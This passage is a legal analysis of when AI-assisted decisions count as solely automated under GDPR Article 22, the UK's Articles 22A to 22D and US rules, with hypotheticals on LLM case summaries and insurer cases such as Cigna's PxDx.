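If a decision counts as automated, Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles the person subject to it to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate. The customer asked for an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. It might be enough to tell the customer how far a change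 in their data would have led to a different result.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot require that trade secrets always come first.

The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest the decision. If a customer learns that an old, wrongly recorded debt made their score too low, they can produce the receipt instead of merely saying that they disagree.

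The judgment is harder to apply to an LLM than to a credit score. A scoring formula has fixed inputs and weights, so the company can calculate what the result would have been without the debt. An LLM that reads 300 pages of medical records has no list of factors to disclose. It can generate reasons for its recommendation on request, but these may not match what produced the recommendation, and the Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied".

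An organisation could instead run the model again on altered files. If the model recommends refusal in 46 of fifty runs on a claimant's file, but in only 9 of fifty once the missed appointments are removed, the organisation can tell the claimant that the missed appointments largely determined the result. This works for an LLM because it requires only the model's outputs. But someone has to choose which facts to change, and the obvious choices are the facts that appear in the summary. If the model ignored a letter, nobody may think to test it.

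### Which step decides the 300-page file?

In the hypothetical case, an LLM's one-page summary of a disability claimant's file recommends refusing the claim, and an official approves the refusal in two minutes. The refusal has legal effects, so the dispute would be about which step counts as the decision and whether that step was solely automated.

The recommendation is the closest equivalent to SCHUFA's score. It evaluates the claimant, the model produces it without human help, and an official acts on it. If officials in that office approve nearly every recommended refusal, the recommendation appears to be the decision, and the official's approval no longer takes the case outside Article 22. The agency could object that *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies, but the Austrian ruling on AMAS makes that objection weak.

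A high rate of agreement is still ambiguous. Suppose officials approve 97 of every 100 recommended refusals. They may be following the model blindly, or they may be reading the files and reaching the same conclusions because the model is good. The agency could find out by hiding the recommendation from officials in a random sample of cases. If officials refused 95 of 100 comparable claimants without seeing it, the recommendation would be changing few outcomes. If they refused only 60, it would account for about 37 refusals in every hundred, and the agency could hardly deny that its officials drew strongly on it. Even the first result wouldn't help officials who never open a file, because they depend on the model even when it is right.

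The summary is a harder case. Suppose that, in response to *SCHUFA*, the agency switches off the recommendation and keeps only the summary. The model no longer suggests an outcome for the official to follow, as a lender follows a low score, but the official knows only what the summary says about the claimant. If the summary mentions the missed assessments and leaves out the neurologist's letter on page 212, it has probably determined the outcome of the claim.

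The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" could cover an AI summary of a case file. But if every automated step that shapes what an official knows were a decision, so would be the search function that finds the file, or the translation of a foreign medical report. A sensible test would be whether the software evaluates the person. Software that chooses which ten facts from 300 pages matter for a disability claim does this, because the choice depends on a view of what makes such a claim strong or weak. Translating a medical report does not, although a bad translation could do great harm. No CJEU judgment has adopted this test, and a court that wanted to keep Article 22 narrow could reasonably treat a summary without a recommendation as only evidence.

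The official's approval is a decision on any reading. The Amsterdam approach applies to it, so the agency would have to show what the official did. The official spent two minutes on the case and did not contact the claimant, and there is no record of which pages the official opened. That evidence looks much like Uber's. The claimant could therefore win without showing that the summary or the recommendation was itself the decision, because an approval that adds nothing leaves the whole process automated.

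If she wins that point, the agency needs an exception. It has no contract with her, and her consent would be doubtful because she depends on the benefit and cannot apply elsewhere, so it would need a statute that authorises automated refusals and contains safeguards. Her file also contains health data, so the statute would have to serve a substantial public interest. An agency that bought the model to save time may well have no such statute, in which case the refusal is unlawful even if she was not entitled to the benefit.

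If the official instead spends an hour on the case, reads the key documents, finds page 212 and still refuses, Article 22 does not apply, even though the official started from the same summary. The claimant would have to rely on ordinary administrative law and the general rules of the GDPR.

### An appeal to a human who asks the same model

Suppose a statute does authorise the agency's system and gives claimants the right to human intervention. The claimant exercises that right. A second official opens her case, asks the same model whether the refusal was correct, gets the answer yes, and confirms the refusal.

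The safeguard of human intervention makes sense only if the intervention is not itself an automated decision. The GDPR does not say that the person who intervenes must work without software, and it would be odd if an official could not search a file electronically. The agency can therefore argue from the wording alone that a human has intervened, but this argument fails when the reasoning in the Uber case is applied to the appeal. If the second official adds nothing to the model's answer, their part in the appeal is as symbolic as the first official's approval, and the claimant has received another automated decision. She would then be entitled to human intervention against that decision too, and so on without end.

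Using the same model on appeal also has a practical drawback, because it may repeat the errors the appeal is meant to catch. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong because the model missed a decisive document, and that it misses the same document again four times out of five. If all 50 claimants appeal to officials who rely on a second run, about 10 of them succeed. A different model might do better, since it would miss partly different documents, but using it would not turn the official's approval into a human decision.

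The agency could fairly reply that the second run would include the claimant's letter of appeal, and that if the letter says "see page 212", almost any current model will find the page and take it into account. A model might even do so more reliably than an official with forty appeals to decide. But this works only if the claimant knows which document the model missed, so the explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is especially important at this stage. A claimant who receives the summary along with the refusal can see that it does not mention the neurologist.

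Using the same model on appeal is easier to justify if the official first reads the objection and the documents it mentions, forms a view, and only then asks the model for other relevant passages. The official then uses the model to find evidence, and can explain the outcome without referring to the model's opinion. The official's power to reverse the refusal also matters, because an official who may only send the case back for another run cannot meaningfully intervene.

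### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a provision that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the three exceptions applies. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft for the member states, shows the Commission's wording.

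Logically, this changes very little. A ban with three exceptions and a permission limited to the same three cases allow the same decisions, and the CJEU had already read Article 22 as a ban. Losing the word "right" could still matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might interpret conditions on a permission less strictly.

The change to the contract exception is more substantial. At present, a decision must be "necessary" for the contract, and on a strict reading an automated decision isn't necessary if an employee could reasonably make it. The Commission wanted the exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender with enough loan officers to consider every application could then automate every decision and still rely on the exception. A recital added that a company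 with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive, but the company wouldn't have to compare them with a decision made by a person.

Industry representatives welcomed the proposal as a step in the right direction. They have a reasonable point about legal certainty, because a human could also take nearly any decision that software takes, so the contract exception would rarely apply under a test of strict necessity. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* argued that the proposal would weaken the structure of Article 22 and make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. Both descriptions are accurate, and the two sides disagree over whether easier automation is desirable when a person can still ask for human review afterwards. Much depends on how many people ask, and on whether the human reviewer does more than consult the same model.

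The member states' compromise draft of 20 February 2026 deleted the change, and EDRi urged them not to reopen the question. In May, however, the Cyprus presidency put a new draft to them that did so (Council of the EU, 2026). It dropped the Commission's most criticised phrasing and restored the statement that people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported the restored right. But the draft also brought back the Commission's point about contracts, the part of the proposal with the most practical effect. Under the draft's recital, the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

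*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier version. They revised the package between May and October, so its wording on Article 22 may now differ from the May draft. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a final text.

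Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft changes the words "decision" and "solely", so the *SCHUFA* and Amsterdam rulings would still apply. The disability claimant's position would not change either, because a state benefit does not depend on a contract. But if a private disability insurer's refusal counted as solely automated, the insurer could more easily defend it as necessary for the contract, even if it employed claims handlers who could have read the file. The insurer would still need explicit consent or a suitable law to use the health data in the file, and the policyholder would still have the right to ask a claims handler to review the refusal.

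## What counts as meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR does not define human involvement, so a bank could argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated because a clerk can stop any automated refusal, even if the clerk never reads a file. Since 2018, regulators have rejected that argument in increasing detail. They now look at what the clerk read, understood and was free to change.

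### The guidelines of 2018

The EU's national data protection authorities jointly published guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines' central warning that "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data, must make sure that human oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

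For human involvement to count as meaningful, the guidelines require a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They also expect the organisation to record in its written risk assessment how far humans take part and at what stage.

A trainee who reads the whole file but has to follow the software lacks authority, and a director who can overrule any decision but opens no files has not considered the relevant data. An organisation can prove authority with a job description and competence with a training certificate. The duty to consider the relevant data is the only one of the three requirements that concerns what happened in a particular case, and compliance with it is the hardest to prove afterwards.

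In 2018 the software in question usually produced a score or a category, which a reviewer would not mistake for the case file. An LLM's summary is easier to mistake for the file because it is written in sentences and mentions the person's circumstances. The guidelines did not address reviewers who learn about a case from the same kind of software that recommended the outcome.

### The UK puts the test into statute

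The UK Parliament adopted the regulators' idea in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation relied on profiling to reach the decision.

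Parliament relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions at the same time. The old Article 22 banned those with significant effects unless an exception applied. Article 22C now allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond to it and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are still banned unless the person explicitly consents, or unless the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Organisations also may not fully automate a significant decision if their legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance.

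A UK employer that admits to rejecting applicants automatically therefore has to provide safeguards, while a French employer has to qualify for an exception. UK employers should have less reason to stage a human review, because it is easier for them to admit that there was none. They still have some reason to, since the safeguards cost money and rejected applicants may be more likely to complain if they know that software made the decision.

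Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, make regulations specifying which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The minister could use this power to decide whether reading an AI summary is enough.

The Act contains two further versions of the test. The police version covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For intelligence services such as MI5, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gave no person a chance to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stopped it but never looked at it, although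 regulators reject this kind of review elsewhere.

### The five criteria in the UK draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, explained the new definition in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
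- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and factors that the decision rested on.

The ICO calls this list non-exhaustive and expects reviewers to apply it to every decision about a person. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

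Organisations can reasonably object that reading a sample of files carefully may reveal more mistakes than skimming all of them. Suppose software rejects 500 applicants and 20 of the rejections are wrong. A manager who properly reads 50 of the files, chosen at random, will find at least one mistake nearly nine times out of ten. The same manager, given a few minutes for each of the 500 files, might find none. Spot checks are therefore a good way to audit software, but the manager's sample will contain only about two of the 20 wrongly rejected applicants, and no one will have reviewed the rest. The ICO's position makes sense if the purpose is to protect each applicant, and an organisation that wants reliable software needs the sample as well.

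The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before anyone considers a particular case. Someone who only enters the data is not meaningfully involved either. The organisation should keep a record of how the human took part.

The ICO's example of sufficient involvement is an HR manager who issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. This is an easy case because the manager can quickly review a few late arrivals, and no software has interpreted them. The guidance is less helpful when the underlying material runs to hundreds of pages and the reviewer wants software to read it.

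The fifth criterion is also worded more narrowly than the 2018 guidelines. The European authorities wanted the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, whereas the ICO refers to the data "on which the decision was based". If a model overlooks the one letter that explains a claimant's missed appointments, the recommendation arguably was not based on that letter, and an organisation that reads the criterion literally could say its reviewer had no duty to look for it. The ICO probably did not intend this, and it could fix it by returning to the older wording in the final version.

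The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in August Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the ICO expected to finish it over the summer. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The previous version stays available until the ICO finalises the new one, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

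A statutory code of practice will follow, probably in 2027. It will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account, as Arnold & Porter explain.

### What organisations say they do

The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), collects evidence on current practice. Among organisations that have adopted AI, 84 per cent said they check its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. In a 2024 survey, 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making, rising to 10 per cent of large businesses.

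The assessment suggests the 1 per cent figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement, and notes that many organisations classify theirs as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". This explanation assumes those labels are accurate, but the ICO's own research on recruitment gives good reason to doubt them.

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke with 30 employers. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's key finding that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many of these employers had described their tools as decision support, but often no human was meaningfully involved. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* adds that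 the human review that organisations claimed to carry out was often inconsistent or superficial.

Findings from thirty employers can't establish a national rate, and the ICO's use of "likely" shows that it was drawing an inference. But if many employers who describe their systems as "decision support" are wrong, the 1 per cent figure is probably too low, and some of the 84 per cent who check outputs must be doing so in ways that would fail the five criteria.

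The ICO considered going further by describing the stages of automation in detail, with the degree of human involvement at each, and specifying which stages count as meaningful. This option also included a review of available technical measures. The impact assessment rated the option poorly for deliverability, partly because smaller organisations might struggle with it. The ICO would also have had to decide where on such a scale to place a reviewer who reads only a summary.

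### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025, after a public consultation. The guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guidance as practical help, and gives time pressure and unclear systems as examples of what can undermine a review. According to the authority's summary of the consultation, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), respondents had wanted more practical examples and clarity about the document's legal status.

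The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's consultation draft of March 2025 goes well beyond the ICO's list. Under the draft, the reviewer, or "assessor", should be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, the software flags an empty address field as suspicious, but the person has a protected address. If assessors cannot consider such facts, the authority warns, the decision may still count as solely automated.

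According to the draft, an organisation can also give assessors power on paper and withdraw it in practice. Staff at Polish employment offices could correct an algorithm's profile of a jobseeker, but their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. They rarely made changes because they feared punishment. The authority also wants organisations to monitor how often assessors disagree with the software, but this can discourage disagreement in the same way.

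In the draft, assessors' competence depends partly on whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. They should also know roughly how it reaches its results, because otherwise they would essentially have to redo the whole evaluation to judge the outcome. This is a problem when the algorithm is an LLM, because nobody can trace its reasoning step by step. A reviewer who can't understand how the model reached its recommendation has to go back to the file to judge it, which loses much of the time the organisation hoped to save.

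To test whether a review works, the authority suggests planting misleading data or wrong outputs among the real cases. This helps to show whether reviewers rarely disagree with the software because it is good or because they are inattentive. If a reviewer overrules 1 per cent of real recommendations but catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the software is probably good. If the same reviewer catches only two, their signature is little evidence that a recommendation is sound. The planted cases must not lead to real decisions, and they have to resemble the mistakes the software makes. An LLM, for example, may leave a decisive document out of a fluent summary, which is hard to notice.

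The authority has also punished a company for the timing of its reviews. In August 2026 it fined Uber about 825 million euros for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities.

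A driver who loses a week's income before anyone looks at the case has already suffered the effect, so a later review comes too late. But some account blocks are urgent, because if a thief takes over a driver's account, waiting for a reviewer could endanger passengers. UK law handles this more easily than the GDPR, since a company may block the account automatically and offer a human review afterwards, as long as it uses no sensitive data.

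### Four other tests

California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or healthcare. The rules on automated decisions don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses without such a reviewer must notify people in advance, explain the technology and usually let them opt out. Instead of the opt-out, a business can offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

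Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one before the original took effect. The new law applies where an automated system materially influences an important decision. It provides for human involvement only after an adverse decision, when the affected person can request meaningful human review and reconsideration, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

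New York City, by contrast, tests how much weight an employer gives a tool's output, and its law doesn't describe what a good reviewer does. Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit, and notice to candidates, when an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules limit this to employers that rely solely on the tool's score, classification or recommendation, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview 60 per cent is not covered, even if the interviewer saw the score first and marked accordingly.

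Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 is the only one of these tests whose legal text names automation bias.

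For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would accept three in ten false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both would accept about one in eleven. If both read the same LLM's description of why the faces match, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the figure could rise towards three in ten. The Act does not address that possibility. It also lets EU or national law drop the two-person check where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where the technology is most used.

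Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What the human must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft guidance | Articles in force since February 2026; guidance not final | Review every case, understand the system, consider the data behind the decision, have authority to change it | Before the decision applies |
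| Dutch guidance on Article 22 GDPR | Final since July 2025 | Weigh all relevant factors, including those the algorithm lacks, with enough time and real freedom to disagree | Before the final decision |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, have authority to change the decision | While making the decision |
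| Colorado's 2026 law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reconsider an adverse decision, as far as commercially reasonable | Afterwards, on request |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | No standard for the reviewer; the weight of the tool's output determines whether the law applies | No set time |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to hiring and biometric systems from 2 December 2027 | Understand the system, resist over-reliance, be able to override or stop it; two people confirm a biometric match | While the system is in use |

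### Three reviewers, one job application

All six sets of rules can apply to hiring, so an invented job application is a fair way to compare them. A woman's application is forty pages long and includes a CV, work samples, references and an interview transcript. An LLM writes a one-page summary and recommends rejection. The summary mentions a two-year gap in her employment but leaves out page 31, where a former manager explains that she was ill with cancer.

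The employer has 500 such applications. At two minutes a page, a recruiter would need about 667 hours to read them all and about 17 to read only the summaries. Anyone proposing a rule that requires the recruiter to read everything has to justify the extra 650 hours.

The first recruiter reads only the summary, but is well trained, spends twenty minutes on it, and often rejects the model's advice, so this is not rubber-stamping. The second recruiter gives the application and the summary to another LLM, asks whether the first LLM got it right, and approves the rejection if the answer is yes. In the third version there is no recruiter. The employer's records name an AI agent as the reviewer, and the agent has full access to the file and may reverse the recommendation.

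| Rule | Reads only the summary | Asks a second LLM | AI agent as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Probably automated | Probably automated | Automated |
| Dutch guidance | Probably automated | Probably automated | Automated |
| California | Automated, since page 31 is relevant | Automated, for the same reason | Automated |
| Colorado | Weak as a reconsideration | Weak as a reconsideration | Agent may decide, but cannot be the human reviewer |
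| New York City | Audit needed if the summary comes with a recommendation | Depends on the weight of each model's output | Audit needed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable | Not human oversight |

The first recruiter meets most of the UK criteria in substance. The recruiter reviews the case before the rejection, has real authority and uses it. The exception is the fifth criterion, which the recruiter meets only in form, having taken into account a one-page summary of the data but none of the data itself. The employer might answer that it based its decision on the summary, so the recruiter considered everything the decision was based on. If the ICO accepted that, any organisation could satisfy the criterion by shortening the summary.

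The Dutch questions show the problem more directly, because they include whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, or can get it. This recruiter has much less. A recruiter who opened the file and searched it seriously would pass even without finding page 31, since competent people miss things too. California's wording leads to the same conclusion, because the manager's letter is plainly "other information" relevant to the decision.

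Article 14 of the AI Act is easier to satisfy because it concerns oversight of the system and does not expressly require anyone to read the file in each case. A recruiter who knows that LLMs leave things out and is able to override them fits its wording fairly well, though a court might accept that anyone who really understands this limitation would open at least some of the files. The summariser should still count as high-risk even if its supplier argues that it only does preparatory work, because the exemption for such work does not cover systems that profile people, and this one evaluates a candidate.

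New York City's law has a gap when an employer turns off an AI tool's recommendations but still reads its summaries of candidates. The city's rules cover scores, tags, rankings and recommendations, and exclude tools that only transcribe or translate text. A prose summary falls somewhere between the two. A summary that begins "two-year unexplained gap" has much the same effect as a low score, but the employer could plausibly say it received no score.

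The woman's illness also matters under UK law. The model processed the page that mentions her cancer, although the summary leaves it out. If the process counts as solely automated and used her health data, the ordinary safeguards aren't enough, and the employer also needs her explicit consent or one of the narrow public-interest grounds.

The second recruiter probably made the outcome more accurate by asking a different LLM to look for omissions, since that model would have a good chance of finding page 31. But the recruiter contributed only the question, and would have no way of knowing if the model missed that page.

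The recruiter's authority to change the decision is also only formal here, because the recruiter changes it exactly when the second model gives a different result from the first. The Dutch draft recommends a "team-in-the-loop" for complicated systems, in which assessors work with colleagues who understand the software. The second model does not count as a member of such a team, because the draft describes people with different expertise dividing up a judgment, and in this case no person has judged the candidate.

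Read mechanically, New York's test would let an employer avoid the audit by buying a second model. If the employer gives both models' recommendations equal weight, neither outweighs every other criterion, and the employer relies solely on neither. The sensible answer is to treat the two models as one automated process, which the city's definition is broad enough to allow.

The second recruiter could meet the stricter tests by asking the model to list every passage that explains or contradicts a statement in the summary, instead of asking it for a verdict. The model would return page 31, and the recruiter would read the manager's letter and decide how much it matters. This would take a few minutes longer and still rely on the model to find the right passages, so a strict regulator could object that the recruiter never saw the rest. But the recruiter would have weighed actual evidence about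 this woman and could explain the decision to her.

The AI agent is in some ways the best of the three reviewers. It processes all forty pages of every application before the rejection goes out, can change the result, and can log each step. It could therefore meet much of the ICO's list, but it still fails because the ICO requires a human reviewer. Article 14 likewise requires oversight by natural persons.

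Employers are more likely to name a human supervisor for a group of agents than to name the agent on the form. A supervisor who wrote the agents' instructions and watches a dashboard has not reviewed the individual application, and the ICO's point about designers applies equally to someone who writes a prompt. The employer may argue that the supervisor made the decision in advance, and the ICO accepts a version of this argument in its draft guidance. When a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies the rule, the ICO regards the human as having made the decision. "Reject anyone without a driving licence" could fit that description, but "Reject anyone who seems unreliable" could not, because the agent has to evaluate each person to apply it.

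Under the test for the intelligence services, by contrast, an AI agent could do all the work as long as an officer had the chance to step in.

### Help for the reviewer

The draft chapter with the ICO's five criteria does not mention reviewers who use AI themselves. The Dutch consultation draft does not mention language models, although it was written more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The tests in California, New York City and Article 14 have no specific provision for a reviewer who consults a second model. All of them assume that software produces an output and a human then considers it.

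Regulators have begun to address AI agents, but they have focused mainly on who is responsible for them. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's warning that companies remain responsible for personal data even when their AI acts autonomously. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a call for evidence on agents that will feed into the statutory code. The call's themes include security, logging and who counts as the controller. An employer's responsibility for an agent does not settle whether the agent's review counts as meaningful human involvement.

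The Dutch authority has come closest to the problem in draft guidance on a different right, the right to an explanation. The guidance, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*, sorts models by how well an organisation can explain them and places large neural networks, which include LLMs, among those that nobody can yet explain adequately. If that classification stands, a reviewer can hardly understand an LLM's logic, and so could not meet the fourth UK criterion when reviewing its recommendations. The ICO could avoid this result by reading "logic" loosely, so that a reviewer need only know the model's input, its instructions and how it tends to fail. A recruiter can learn those things in an afternoon, and they would be sufficient reason to open the file.

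UK law already offers a way to account for software that the reviewer uses. Article 22A requires anyone judging human involvement to consider how far the organisation relied on profiling. A second LLM that assesses whether the candidate deserved rejection is profiling her again. Each evaluative model the recruiter consults should therefore count towards treating the decision as automated, while a tool that finds and displays page 31 should count for very little. The ICO could say this in its final guidance without new legislation.

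## Clinical sign-off

In the United States, only licensed clinicians may make certain medical decisions. A doctor who signs a prescription certifies that the drug suits the patient and takes responsibility for the consequences. An insurer's doctor who signs a refusal to pay for care certifies that, in their medical judgment, the patient does not need it.

The law requires a doctor to sign off before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds, but the insurer's software can generally approve a request without one. By contrast, a prescriber must sign before a patient can get a prescription drug. If the sign-off is automated, the likely mistake is therefore a wrongful refusal at an insurer and a harmful prescription at a clinic.

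### Why an insurer needs a doctor to say no

Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat illness or injury. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* explains that neither Congress nor the health department has ever adopted a binding definition of this standard, usually called medical necessity. This is partly because the right treatment depends on the patient, and medical knowledge keeps changing. Private insurers use similar standards. Someone therefore has to apply medical knowledge to each patient's circumstances, and lawmakers have given that job to clinicians.

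Some courts and regulators go further and treat the refusal itself as a medical act. An Arizona court held in 1997 that an insurer's doctor who finds care unnecessary is making a medical decision. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), a law firm's survey of state laws, reports a resulting concern that an insurer that lets software decide whether care is necessary may be practising medicine without a licence.

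### Cigna's batches

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system at the insurer Cigna. Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for refusal, and a company doctor signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do fifty. Company records showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

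At that rate, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than seventy doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna built the system to save money. An ordinary refusal, with a nurse to screen the claim and a doctor to review it, could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests on the list cost about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay. The duty to involve a doctor had protected patients with small claims by making refusals expensive, and signing in batches removed that protection without any change in the law. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal, which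 for the nerve test would be fewer than 900 people a year.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, told ProPublica that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

Muney's defence would be good if the policies had plainly excluded those tests for those illnesses, because a doctor who opened the file would have had nothing to weigh. But Cigna told patients that their care was not medically necessary. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received such a letter about a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented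 without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently considered the records and still got it wrong, so reviewing a patient's records does not guarantee a sensible decision.

Patients sued Cigna, whose policies promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its medical directors did so by using PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He added that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

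Drozd was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he took the patients' allegations as true. He ruled that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on them. He also dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the policy terms that entitled them to the money. Courthouse News reported that he let some claims under California's unfair competition law go forward. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

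The company has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In August 2026, both sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to seek to represent a wider class, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027 (Morbey and Nicholson (2026), in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*). The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

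### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

PxDx compared codes with a list, but the tool in the other leading case, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the program. UnitedHealth is the largest company offering Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the government pays to provide Medicare benefits.

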